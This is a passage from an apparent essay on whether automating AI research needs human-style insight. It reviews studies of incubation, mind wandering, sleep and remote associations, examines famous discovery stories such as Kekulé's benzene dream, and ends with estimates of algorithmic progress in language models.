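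Even if unconscious work occurs, it is unlikely to be ordinary reasoning without awareness. Gilhooly gives the example of multiplying 364 by 279, which requires keeping track of a goal and several intermediate results. According to the standard view in cognitive science, people can hold and use such material only consciously. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whose account of his own discoveries inspired much of this research, likewise said that unconscious work never supplied the result of a long calculation.

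Poincaré imagined ideas as atoms with hooks. Conscious work sets some of them moving, they collide at random during the break, and a few stick together. The psychologist Donald Campbell later described creative thought as blind variation followed by selection, as in natural selection. In Gilhooly's own account, the goal of solving the problem stays active, too weakly for the person to be aware of it, and boosts any memory associated with it. When a promising association becomes active, it and the goal strengthen each other until the person becomes aware of both, which would explain why the answer feels sudden.

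All of these accounts describe a search that generates combinations and keeps the useful ones, so they offer little support for the claim that search cannot replace the process behind new ideas. The difficult part is selecting the useful combinations. Poincaré thought that a mathematician's sense of beauty picked them out, which resembles research taste. In Gilhooly's account, the goal determines which combinations are kept, so no such sense is needed. But he says that his account best fits small tasks such as listing uses, and that larger real-life problems need further work.

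Gwern's proposal to have language models search random pairs of concepts for links resembles Poincaré's account. If incubation works mainly through forgetting, this compute-intensive search would imitate the wrong process.

### Mind wandering

Many people think that good ideas come when they are not thinking about the problem, and an influential experiment seemed to confirm this. In *Inspired by Distraction*, Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012) asked 145 students for unusual uses of two objects, with two minutes for each. Some students then had a 12-minute break, during which they did an easy task, did a demanding task or sat quietly. The rest had no break. In the easy task, students watched a series of digits and occasionally had to say whether a colored one was odd or even. The demanding task was similar, but students had to answer about the previous digit, so they had to keep each one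 in memory.

Everyone then worked on the same two objects again and on two new ones. Students who had done the easy task improved much more on the old objects than any other group, but no group had an advantage on the new ones. The easy task therefore seemed to help with problems that students had already met, rather than making them more creative in general. The easy-task group also reported more mind wandering than the demanding-task group, but did not report thinking more about the uses problems.

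However, the link to mind wandering was indirect. The two groups' ratings differed only slightly (2.47 and 2.15 on a five-point scale), and students gave them from memory after the break. Sitting quietly also leaves the mind free to wander, yet the students who rested did no better than those who had no break.

Attempts to repeat the finding have mostly failed. *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?* (Murray, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments that analyzed data from 443 people. The researchers interrupted participants during the break to ask what they were thinking about, which should be more accurate than asking for a single rating afterward. In the second experiment, which was closer to the original study, people listed uses for a marble or a balloon, did an easy or demanding task for 12 minutes, and then listed uses for the same object again.

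The easy task did produce more mind wandering: participants reported unrelated thoughts on 44% of occasions, compared with 13% in the demanding task. But raters gave the two groups' ideas almost the same scores, 2.48 and 2.51 out of 5. How much an individual's mind wandered didn't predict improvement either. Murray and colleagues also describe failed replications by Smeekens and Kane in 2016 and by Steindorf and colleagues.

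The original experiment by Baird and colleagues gave points for answers that nobody else had given, while the new experiments by Murray and colleagues used human ratings of creativity. The new experiments also had no group that worked without a break, so they tested whether mind wandering makes a break more useful, not whether breaks help at all. But they had larger samples and produced a much bigger difference in mind wandering, and that difference had no apparent effect.

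Murray and colleagues suggest that "mind wandering" is too broad a category, because it includes worrying about an exam as well as moving freely between thoughts, which might be useful. They also suspect that any benefit would take longer than 15 minutes to appear and would involve problems that people care about. Two other studies, the first using number problems and the second three-word puzzles, did find that people whose minds wandered more during a break improved more. Neither study controlled how much people's minds wandered, so it is uncertain whether the wandering caused the improvement. In the second study, some of the wandering may have been about the puzzles.

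In the diary study *When the Muses Strike*, Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019) asked physicists and writers working on their own problems to report their most creative idea each day. About a fifth of these ideas came while their minds were wandering. This shows that useful ideas can occur away from the desk, but not that mind wandering caused them, since an idea might have come just as soon if the person had kept working.

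### Sleep

Most research on sleep and insight uses tasks with a hidden rule. In the number reduction task, each problem is a string made from the digits 1, 4 and 9. The solver compares two digits at a time. If they are the same, the answer is that digit, and if they differ, the answer is the third one. The solver then compares the answer with the next digit in the string. For the string

1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4

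the first pair gives 1. Comparing that 1 with the next digit, 4, gives 9. Continuing to the end produces seven answers:

1 9 1 4 4 1 9

Only the last answer counts. According to *Differential Associations of Early- and Late-Night Sleep with Functional Brain States*, the experimenters don't mention that the last three answers always mirror the three before them. The seventh answer is therefore always the same as the second, and anyone who notices this can stop after two steps.

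Ullrich Wagner and colleagues trained people on this task, then tested them again eight hours later. According to *Dreaming and insight*, more than twice as many discovered the rule after a night's sleep as after the same time awake. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) reports that sleep tripled the proportion who discovered it, from a base rate of about 20%.

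A short nap may be enough to help people discover the rule. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (2021), Célia Lacaux and colleagues used a similar task and measured brain activity during a daytime break. Of the people who entered only N1, the lightest stage of sleep, 83% discovered the rule, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who reached the next stage, N2.

Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task*, tried to confirm this pattern with a different hidden rule. Participants learned to press one of two buttons according to the direction a cloud of dots was moving. Partway through, the color of the dots also began to indicate the correct button, but nobody told the participants. Some noticed and switched to using color, which was much easier. Participants had 20 minutes to nap in the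 middle of the experiment while holding a plastic cup, which would tend to fall and wake them as they entered N2 sleep.

The results contradicted the earlier finding. People who reached N2 sleep were more likely to discover the color rule, while those who reached only N1 were not. The two studies used different tasks, which might explain the disagreement, but together they don't show clearly which stage helps. Both studies also grouped people by how deeply they happened to sleep, and people who fall asleep easily in a laboratory may differ from others in ways that affect the result.

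Sleep has helped less with puzzles that are supposed to need restructuring. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) gave 77 people ten magic tricks to explain, along with the nine-dot problem, a matchstick equation and a puzzle with eight coins. Between their first and second attempts, some people slept for about three hours, some stayed awake and played board games, and others had no break. Sleep did not increase the number of solutions or the share that came with an aha experience. The break itself didn't help with the magic tricks either. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

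The difference between the tasks may explain the difference in results. The number reduction task repeats the same hidden pattern across many examples, and sleep may help people extract it. The nine-dot problem has no such examples to learn from. If this explanation is right, sleep research is more relevant to learning regularities from data, which machine learning already excels at, than to changing how a problem is represented.

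### Remote associations

Unconscious work is supposed to connect ideas that people wouldn't normally think of together. In 1962, the American psychologist Sarnoff Mednick made such connections the basis of a general theory of creativity. He proposed that creative thinking combines associations in new and useful ways, and that a combination is more creative when its parts were less closely related beforehand. He thought two ideas might come together by accident, through their resemblance to each other, or through a link that both have to a third.

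Mednick thought that creative people have flatter hierarchies of associations than other people. When asked for words that go with "table", most people think of "chair". In a steep hierarchy, "chair" and one or two other words are far stronger than the rest, so a person answers quickly and soon runs out. In a flat hierarchy, the common answers are less dominant, so a person starts more slowly but keeps going for longer and reaches less usual words.

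To measure this ability, he devised the Remote Associates Test, which consists of three-word puzzles like the one with "potato", "tooth" and "heart". Gilhooly gives another example:

cottage, blue, mouse

"Cottage" might suggest "garden", "blue" might suggest "sky", and "mouse" might suggest "trap", but none of these responses fits the other two cue words. "Cheese" is a weaker association for each cue, but it fits all three, as in "cottage cheese", "blue cheese" and the food that mice supposedly like. In Mednick's terms, a person with steep hierarchies would keep returning to words such as "sky" and find it hard to reach "cheese".

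A computer could solve the item without a flat hierarchy. Given a large table of word pairs, it could list every word paired with each of the three words in the item and look for one that appears on all three lists. The strength of an association would make no difference, because the program would read each list to the end.

Later studies have only partly supported the theory. In 2013, Mathias Benedek and Aljoscha Neubauer asked people to produce chains of associations and compared those who scored high and low on tests of creativity. The two groups' hierarchies were similar, with common words first and unusual words later. The more creative people produced more associations in the time available, including more uncommon ones, apparently because they moved through a similar sequence faster.

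This result fits the view that a wider search can produce unusual ideas. If creative people reach remote associations by going through the common ones more quickly, then another person, or a machine, could reach them by continuing for longer. But a 2014 study by Yoed Kenett and colleagues suggests that the structure of memory also matters, which is closer to Mednick's view. They built word networks from people's free associations and found that the more creative group's network was better connected and less divided into separate clusters.

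Neither finding is strong evidence about scientific discovery unless the tests predict what people achieve outside the laboratory. Mednick reported a strong correlation of 0.70 between scores on his test and instructors' ratings of creativity, but in only about 20 architecture students. Each question on his test also has a single correct answer, and later research has linked scores to general intelligence and verbal ability. For divergent thinking tests, a 2008 meta-analysis by Kyung Hee Kim found a correlation of about 0.22 with creative achievement, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation between people. The correlation for IQ was slightly lower, at about 0.17.

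### Language models on association tests

Language models learn word patterns from enormous amounts of text, so one might expect them to do well at finding links between words. Published versions of Mednick's test are a poor way to check this, because psychologists have been publishing large sets of three-word items with their answers for decades, and a model's training data may include them.

The Divergent Association Task, which Jay Olson and colleagues introduced in 2021, has no fixed answers to memorize. Test takers name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program then measures how far apart the words are, based on how often they appear in similar contexts, so "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "parliament". The score is the average distance between seven of the words, multiplied by 100.

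In 2023, Honghua Chen and Nai Ding found that GPT-4 scored higher than 96% of people on this task. In a 2026 comparison with 100,000 people by Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4 again scored higher than the average person. But the more creative half of the participants had a higher average than any model tested, and the top tenth were further ahead. The most creative people also did better than the models at short pieces of creative writing. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these results set a lower limit on what current models can do.

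Such scores count against a simple version of the objection, that machines can't make remote associations. But they are weak evidence that models can produce useful new ideas. A short program could score extremely well without producing any, just by choosing words that are far apart on the map of meanings used to score the test.

Measures of distance also don't always match human judgments of creativity. Murray and colleagues used a similar program to check their raters' scores for uses of a marble or a balloon. The correlation between the program's scores and the raters' was only 0.22 before the break and 0.13 after it. A use for a balloon can be remote because it is ingenious or because it makes no sense. For research, telling ingenious ideas from senseless ones is at least as important as generating remote ideas.

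### Whether restarting an agent could replace a break

If people benefit from breaks mainly because they forget a wrong approach, an AI research agent might benefit from a restart. An agent usually works from a context, which is the text it can currently read, including its instructions, earlier reasoning and results. A person's memory of a misleading cue fades during a break, but a failed approach stays in the agent's context in full, however much time passes. Starting again with a clean context would remove it at once.

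This is an inference from experiments on people, but a study of language models offers related evidence. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models performed 39% worse on average when they received a task's instructions over several messages instead of all at once. The models often made an early assumption and failed to recover when it turned out to be wrong. The researchers advised users to gather the instructions and start a new conversation. This supports restarting after a wrong turn, although the tasks were much shorter than a research project.

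Restarting the agent could fail because the new copy has the same training and may choose the same wrong approach again. Deleting the context can't remove an assumption that the model learned in training, just as a break is unlikely to make a person forget what a box is normally for. A complete restart also discards useful results, so the agent may waste time repeating experiments. Keeping a summary would avoid this, but the summary might preserve the assumption that caused the problem.

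Restarting an agent would also not reproduce every possible benefit of a break. If unconscious work matters, the agent would need extra computation to search for new associations. If chance cues matter, it would need new information, perhaps from reading papers on other subjects before returning to the problem.

An experiment could test whether restarting helps agents because they forget a misleading idea or because they get several independent attempts, which is another form of search. Agents would receive problems with and without a misleading hint. After failing, some would continue from their full record, some would restart with only the original problem and no hint, and others would restart with a summary of their results. All would use the same total amount of computation. If forgetting explains the benefit, restarts should help mainly after a misleading hint. If they helped equally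 without one, independent attempts would be the more likely explanation.

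## Discovery stories and scientists observed at work

People who believe that a few flashes of insight account for most major discoveries usually cite stories about famous scientists. Hu (2018) notes that the popular idea of insight comes from tales such as Newton's apple and Archimedes' bath. Four checks help to sort such stories, including those about AI methods:

1. How long after the event did someone first tell the story? People forget how they reached an idea and fill in the gaps.
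2. Who told it, and for what purpose? A speech at a celebration calls for a better story than a letter to a colleague does.
3. Do letters, notebooks or drafts from the time agree with it?
4. How much earlier work does it leave out? An idea looks more like a leap if nobody mentions the steps before it.

### Kekulé's benzene ring

In January 1865, the German chemist August Kekulé proposed that the six carbon atoms in benzene form a closed ring. In an 1890 speech, which Rocke translates in *It Began with a Daydream*, Kekulé said the idea came to him while he was dozing by his fire in Ghent. He saw rows of atoms twisting like snakes, and one snake seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out the consequences. If this happened as he described, it was probably early in 1862.

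He therefore told the story in public about 28 years after the event, at a celebration of his theory in Berlin. According to *The Fictitious Kekulé-dream* (Tansjö, 1993), he brought up his visions while discussing whether he was a genius. *Chemistry in soft focus* (Chemistry in Britain, 2002) adds that the benzene vision looks suspiciously like an earlier one, in which Kekulé said he had seen atoms form chains while riding a London bus. A dream also requires no credit to predecessors, but Kekulé knew about the work of two. Archibald Couper had proposed two ring-shaped molecules in 1858, and Josef Loschmidt had drawn a large circle in 1861 to stand for the unknown core of benzene compounds.

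Rocke nevertheless thinks Kekulé was sincere, though he concedes that Kekulé could have misremembered. By 1890 nobody had contested Kekulé's claim to the benzene theory, so he did not need the story to defend it, and he told his audience that success in science takes much more than dreaming. Kekulé's son wrote, in a passage that Tansjö quotes, that his father had described the vision several times to family, friends and colleagues. This makes it less likely that Kekulé invented it for the speech, although the son was writing in 1927. Tansjö accepts that Kekulé had the vision but thinks he used the German word for "snake" only as a figure of speech for a twisting chain. Linda Hall Library's *August Kekulé* (2017) reports that most historians see no reason to doubt the story, while others remain skeptical.

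Documents from the 1860s don't settle the matter. On January 11, 1865, Kekulé wrote to his former student Adolf Baeyer that in his clearer moments he had "dreamed a lot and sometimes even concocted theories". This could refer to visions or just to idle thought. He also told Baeyer not to expect much from his coming paper, because nothing in it was both new and good.

Most importantly, the popular story leaves out the evidence for the ring. Rocke points out that chemists could draw more than 200 arrangements of six carbon and six hydrogen atoms that fit the known rules. To choose among them, they counted isomers, which are different compounds made of the same atoms. In a symmetrical ring, all six hydrogen positions are equivalent, so replacing one hydrogen with another group should always give the same compound. Replacing two should give three possible compounds, because the new groups can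 be next to each other, opposite each other, or separated by one position. In a straight chain, the ends differ from the middle, so replacing just one hydrogen could give more than one compound.

In 1862, the number of isomers chemists had reported did not fit a ring structure for benzene. They thought that benzene had two isomers, that some compounds with one hydrogen atom replaced had two or three, and that a related substance with only five carbon atoms existed. During 1863 and 1864, several chemists showed that these findings were wrong, while others discovered more compounds with two hydrogen atoms replaced. By 1864, the known isomers were starting to match the pattern expected from a ring. That August, a paper on these isomers by Bernhard Tollens and Rudolf Fittig finally spurred Kekulé to act, because it meant that rivals were close behind him.

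His 1865 paper was still hesitant. He drew the molecule as a straight row, with arrows to show that the ends were connected, and did not describe a hexagon. He published a fuller argument in 1866. In 1872, he suggested that the single and double bonds in the ring rapidly change places, which explained why benzene behaved more symmetrically than his original structure implied.

Even if the vision happened exactly as Kekulé told it, it gave him a candidate structure that the evidence of the time seemed to rule out. Other people's laboratory work over the next two years made it a theory he could defend. The vision may have helped him restructure the problem by seeing that a chain could close, but that was only one part of the discovery.

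### Poincaré's omnibus

Henri Poincaré's story has better support. In 1880, he was studying a new family of functions, which he called Fuchsian. Gable and colleagues quote his later recollection of boarding an omnibus for an excursion: "the instant I set my foot on the step the idea came to me". The idea was that the transformations he had used to define his functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which parallel lines don't follow the usual rules. He felt certain of it at once and checked it later.

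Poincaré told this story in a 1908 lecture on mathematical invention, also about 28 years after the event. He was arguing that unconscious work matters, so he had a reason to choose striking examples. But documents from 1880 support the mathematical part of the story, though no document can confirm that the idea came to him on the step of a bus. That June, he pointed out the connection with non-Euclidean geometry in a supplement to his entry in a French Academy of Sciences competition.

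Poincaré's own account includes much of the earlier work. Tabor's *Scientific discoveries in dreams* describes a night when Poincaré felt ideas colliding until two of them joined, which solved a problem he had struggled with for two weeks. Poincaré places that night before the bus ride. By the time he boarded, he had already defined the transformations and knew the geometry, so he only had to notice that they matched.

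Retellings can leave out this background. Gable and colleagues describe the bus ride as the moment when the foundation of non-Euclidean geometry came to Poincaré, but Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai had published that geometry about fifty years earlier. Poincaré's memory is good evidence that a solution can feel sudden and arrive away from the desk. It doesn't show whether he had been working on the problem unconsciously or recognized a familiar pattern, as Herbert Simon's theory would suggest.

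### Archimedes, Mendeleev and Loewi

The earliest surviving version of the story of Archimedes' bath is by the Roman architect Vitruvius, who wrote roughly two centuries after Archimedes died. In the story, Archimedes notices the water rising as he gets into the bath and realizes how to test whether a crown is pure gold. Archimedes' own treatise on floating bodies consists of geometrical proofs and mentions neither the bath nor the crown.

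Baylor, in *What Do We Really Know About Mendeleev's Dream of the Periodic Table?*, found no first-hand report that Dmitri Mendeleev saw the periodic table of the elements in a dream, only a colleague's second-hand account. Baylor also describes archival research by B. M. Kedrov, who concluded that Mendeleev had discovered the table before the alleged dream. Mendeleev may have dreamed afterward of a better way to arrange it. Tabor, however, repeats the story of the discovery in a dream as fact, and Meta-Synthesis' *The INTERNET Database of Periodic Tables* presents it as a passage from Mendeleev's diary.

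In 1903, the German physiologist Otto Loewi had the idea that nerves send signals by releasing chemicals, but he couldn't think of an experiment to test it. By his own account, one came to him in a dream in 1920. He wrote it down but couldn't read his notes the next morning. When the dream returned the following night, he went straight to the laboratory and carried out the experiment on a frog heart. He shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 1936.

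The version Tabor quotes dates from 1960, forty years after the event. According to Baylor, Loewi seems never to have written a report of the dream itself. Around 1955, Loewi came across a paper he had written in 1918 that used a similar method for another purpose, and he concluded that the dream had combined this method with his old hypothesis. He also thought he would have rejected the experiment if he had considered it carefully in the daytime. If he was right, sleep may have helped partly by suspending his judgment long enough for him to test a doubtful idea.

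A story can lack evidence and still be true, so it is useful to separate the unsupported parts from those that historians have good reason to reject:

| Story | What documents support | What remains unsupported | What is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kekulé | He had the ring theory by January 1865 | A vision by the fire gave him the idea | The ring was already a well-supported theory when he woke |
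| Poincaré | He had made the connection by June 1880 | It came to him as he boarded a bus | He founded non-Euclidean geometry |
| Archimedes | He proved results about floating bodies | He had a sudden idea in the bath | Nothing known |
| Mendeleev | He drafted the table in 1869 | He later dreamed of a better layout | A dream gave him the original table |
| Loewi | He had used a similar method in 1918 | A dream gave him the experiment | Nothing known |

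### Weisberg's case against genius

Robert Weisberg, who co-wrote the 1981 study of the nine-dot problem, has challenged such stories more generally. In case studies of scientists, inventors and artists, he argued that famous creators used ordinary thinking, starting from existing work, changing it in stages and correcting their mistakes.

One of his main examples is the double-helix model of DNA that James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953. Linus Pauling had already discovered a helix in proteins by building models, and Watson and Crick adopted his method. They also relied on X-ray evidence from Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins. Their first model, in 1951, was wrong because it had three strands instead of two and put the backbones on the inside. The psychologist Gary Klein counts the same discovery as an insight, and points out in *Seeing What Others Don't* that the double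 helix surprised even Watson and Crick. Both descriptions could be right, since a series of ordinary steps can lead to a surprising result.

Weisberg's method relies on drafts and failed models, which preserve what people put on paper or built but not what they thought in between. A series of small changes could therefore hide a large change in how someone understood the problem. His cases show that the popular stories leave out a great deal of stepwise work, but they can't show that stepwise work was all that happened.

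### Recordings of laboratory meetings

Researchers who watch scientists at work don't have to rely on decades-old memories. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. His paper *How scientists think* describes how he recorded their weekly meetings, where members presented results and colleagues questioned them, and interviewed the presenters before and after. He relied mainly on the meetings because the scientists were already thinking aloud there, and because in interviews they often couldn't remember the steps that had led to a new concept. If scientists forget these steps during a project, accounts written decades later deserve even more caution.

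Times Higher Education reports that more than half of the experiments the scientists discussed gave unexpected results. Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* quotes a similar figure and adds that in some laboratories more than 75% of the data was unexpected. Dunbar rejected the idea that a single revolutionary result makes scientists change their minds, and found that laboratories had well-developed ways of handling surprises. At four meetings of an immunology laboratory, members proposed more new hypotheses about unexpected results than about expected ones, which fits Simon's view that surprise prompts discovery.

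Analogies were also common, and Dunbar counted 99 of them in 16 meetings. Mixing Memory (2005), a blog about cognitive science, lists their four main uses as forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, fixing an experiment and explaining a result. The biologists mostly drew close analogies. One scientist, for example, compared the Ebola virus with the herpes virus to explain why Ebola was better for studying a particular question. Analogies from outside biology were rare and mainly served to explain a point to colleagues, although writers on creativity often emphasize distant analogies, such as the comparison between an atom and the solar system that Ernest Rutherford supposedly used.

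However, very close analogies may have limits. According to *Kevin Dunbar*, a summary of Dunbar's 2010 talk, laboratories that weren't making progress tended to compare findings only with others from the same organism. Comparisons with a different organism may therefore be especially useful. They require broad knowledge of biology but don't require connecting unrelated subjects.

Dunbar also taped a meeting in which scientists made a discovery about how certain cells spread into particular regions of the body. He was following four projects in one of the laboratories, and this was one of two that led to discoveries. Neither he nor the scientists knew the discovery was coming when he chose the project, so hindsight did not influence his choice. His analysis found that the scientists' concepts changed, and that the change involved analogies, unexpected findings and reasoning as a group. At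 least part of this restructuring took place aloud, in a conversation that an observer could follow.

These were only four laboratories in one experimental science, and mathematicians or AI researchers may work differently. A scientist might also have had an idea alone before bringing it to a meeting. Stuart (2019), in *Everyday Scientific Imagination*, studied two systems biology laboratories and found that more senior scientists valued imagination more highly, mainly because they thought it helped them solve problems. Their opinion doesn't show how they reached any particular idea.

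### A diary of physicists' and writers' ideas

The diary study by Gable and colleagues covers ideas that come outside meetings, and its participants reported them within hours rather than decades later. Across two samples, 72 physicists and 113 writers received a survey each evening for one or two weeks. It asked about their best idea of the day, including what they had been doing and thinking about when it came.

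Gable and colleagues counted an idea as coming from mind wandering only if the person was doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something other than the problem. About a fifth of the ideas in each sample met this test. The share for physicists alone must be lower, because only 18.8% of their ideas in the first sample and 12.3% in the second came while they were doing something unrelated to work, whatever they were thinking about.

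Participants rated the ideas that came during mind wandering about as creative and important as their other ideas, both on the same day and three or six months later. Such ideas seemed more common when people were stuck on a problem. They made up 26% of ideas about those problems in the first sample and 20% in the second, compared with 14% and 9% for problems on which people were making steady progress. The discovery stories therefore have some basis in fact. But even when people were stuck, about three-quarters of their ideas in the first sample and four-fifths in the second came while they were working on the problem or thinking about it.

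People at first rated ideas that came with an aha experience as more important than other ideas, by about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale in the first sample and 0.7 in the second. By the follow-up, ratings of the aha ideas had fallen almost 0.8 points more than ratings of the others, which removed most or all of the advantage. As with the false insights in laboratory experiments, the aha feeling was a poor predictor of an idea's lasting value.

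Participants judged their own ideas, and most people's best idea of the day is far less important than a theory of benzene's structure. The study therefore can't show whether mind wandering plays a larger role in major discoveries.

### Klein's collection of insights

Klein looked for larger changes in thinking. He collected 120 cases of people unexpectedly changing their understanding of something, using books, news reports and his own interviews. The cases came from science, business, the military and everyday life. He and his research assistant, Andrea Jarosz, classified the cases separately. They agreed on 78% of their ratings at first and on 98% after discussing the differences and adjusting their criteria.

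One of Klein's examples is the biologist Martin Chalfie, who studied the nervous system of a transparent worm. In 1989 he heard a lunchtime speaker mention a jellyfish protein that glows green, and he immediately saw that he could use it to watch cells inside a living worm. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He hadn't been looking for a new method, so he had not been stuck on the problem or taken a break from it.

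Klein reports that 56% of the insights were sudden and 44% gradual. Only 5 of the 120 clearly involved incubation, and 39% had no opportunity for it. Most of the other accounts lacked enough detail to tell. About a quarter of all the insights involved an impasse, and 82% involved a connection between pieces of information, as Chalfie's did.

Study Leadership's *Seeing What Others Don't* (2019), a summary of the book, reports that in 30 of the cases, someone else had the same information but missed the insight. Klein judged that 21 of these people held on to a mistaken idea and that 17 lacked the necessary experience. Fixation and missing knowledge explain many failures without supposing that the successful person had a special mental process. But Klein knew who had succeeded when he made these judgments, which could have influenced them.

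The percentages describe only his collection. He admits that he gathered the cases somewhat haphazardly and that most are successes. Many also rely on later accounts of the kind that the four checks call into question. Because he selected cases in which people changed their understanding, they can't show how often a discovery requires such a change. Even so, few of them clearly follow the classic sequence of impasse, incubation and sudden solution.

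### Multiple discovery

Sometimes several people make the same discovery independently. Kekulé and Couper separately proposed the basic theory of chemical structure in 1858. Marshall and Marshall's *The Periodic Table* describes how Mendeleev and Julius Lothar Meyer both learned of a consistent set of atomic weights at a congress in 1860, then independently drafted tables of the elements. John Newlands had also found a repeating pattern. Mendeleev, Meyer and Newlands all received the Davy Medal, according to Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*.

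The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases, most with two discoverers and a few with as many as nine. Merton thought that many apparently unique discoveries would also have been multiple if other researchers had not stopped when they saw that someone had published first. On this view, a discovery becomes likely once the necessary knowledge and tools are available and enough people are working on the problem. Merton still saw a role for genius, because a great scientist might make many discoveries that would otherwise have taken many different people.

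Several researchers can make the same discovery by chance, even if that discovery was not inevitable. Suppose that a thousand ideas are within reach and a thousand researchers each find one at random. About 37% of the ideas would go undiscovered, 37% would have one discoverer, and 26% would have two or more. More researchers would find more of the ideas, even if nobody became more insightful. But in this model all the ideas are equally easy to find, and the objection to automation concerns ideas that may be much harder than the rest.

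When several people make the same discovery independently, that is evidence that the result did not depend on any one person. It doesn't show that they used ordinary reasoning, since each could have had a flash of insight after learning the same facts. Discoveries described as the same can also differ. Loschmidt's circle for benzene looks like Kekulé's ring, but Loschmidt thought too little was known to choose a structure, while Kekulé argued for one from evidence.

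Defenders of the objection can also point to discoveries that no one else clearly made independently. David Hilbert worked out equations for general relativity at nearly the same time as Einstein in 1915, but he had already heard Einstein lecture on the theory. His work suggests that someone else could complete the mathematics, but it doesn't suggest that anyone else was about to have Einstein's original physical idea.

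### What documents and observation can't show

If unconscious work contributed to an idea, it might leave no trace in scientists' documents or in tapes of their conversations. According to a 2010 American Scientist review of Rocke's book on Kekulé, private reveries leave no paper trail, so a role for imagination is about as hard to disprove as to prove.

It is also impossible to know what would have happened without Kekulé's reverie. He might have reached the benzene ring a few months later by comparing isomer counts, or Fittig might have got there first. Scientists sometimes make the same discovery independently, which makes such alternatives plausible in general but doesn't show what would have happened in a particular case.

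Failed flashes of insight are also mostly missing from discovery stories. According to Tansjö, Kekulé said he had often had visions of moving atoms before the London bus ride, and that nothing of scientific value had come of them. To judge how useful such visions are, one would need to count these failures as well as the two visions he became famous for describing.

Observers have the opposite problem, because they see plenty of ordinary research but few major discoveries. If a field changes its basic ideas once in twenty years, a psychologist who spends a year in four laboratories will probably miss the change. *Recording the Lab* proposes recording research groups continuously, with their consent, and using language models to trace each claim in a finished paper back to the conversation where it first came up. The recordings could capture rarer events and ideas that failed. They would show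 when someone first voiced an idea, but not what had happened in that person's mind beforehand.

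## Where advances in AI methods came from

The objection's first premise is that AI progress depends on special new ideas. The main alternatives are that progress came from many small improvements or from more computing power. Researchers can test the premise unusually directly in machine learning by retraining old models, removing one change at a time and estimating how much each change contributed.

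### Measuring algorithmic progress

The standard measure of progress in AI methods is how much computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If the amount falls, methods have improved. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reported that newer methods could match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less computation. The computation needed had therefore halved, on average, every 18 months or less.

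*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computation needed for a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 implies a gain of about 22,000 times. Over the same period, the computation developers used grew about a millionfold. The paper attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to better algorithms.

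However, they never observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, and their method can't separate better algorithms from better data. Later estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the resources developers need to reach a capability level others have already reached.

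| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | The main training stage, 2012–2023 | About 2.7 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later refinement | 10 times (80% range: 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 16 to 60 times |

A developer can catch up using little computation by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. The 3% figure leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, so it overstates how much the methods improved.

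### A few large gains or many small ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find out which changes produced the 22,000-fold gain. They compared modern transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an earlier design that reads text one piece at a time. According to the November 2026 revision, all the changes they tested together cut the computation needed for small training runs by a factor of only about 8. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into units raised this to 76, still far short of 22,000.

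Their explanation is that a few changes help more as training runs grow. If a transformer's error falls faster with extra computation than an LSTM's, its advantage grows roughly as a power of the computation used, C:

advantage ∝ Cᵏ

Epoch AI quotes two measurements from the original version of the paper. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These figures imply that k is about 0.42, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplied the advantage by about 2.6.

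Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Because these gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is in proportion to their logarithms, which gives the transformer 72% and the first two changes together 88%.

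This is the best evidence that a few ideas mattered far more than the rest, but it rests on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the original LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about five tenfold steps short of the target, and small errors compound over that distance. If the advantage grew 2.2 times per step instead of 2.6, it would grow 52 times over five steps instead of 119. The original version extended its curves further, to 10²³ operations, and reached a figure of more than 20,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference in the curves' slopes by 25% either way. They also acknowledge that better settings might have made large LSTMs look more efficient.

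Measured progress also depends on scale. In their analysis, the gain of mixture-of-experts models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can therefore keep adding to measured progress for years without any new idea. This may be why Ho and colleagues saw no slowdown after the transformer appeared.

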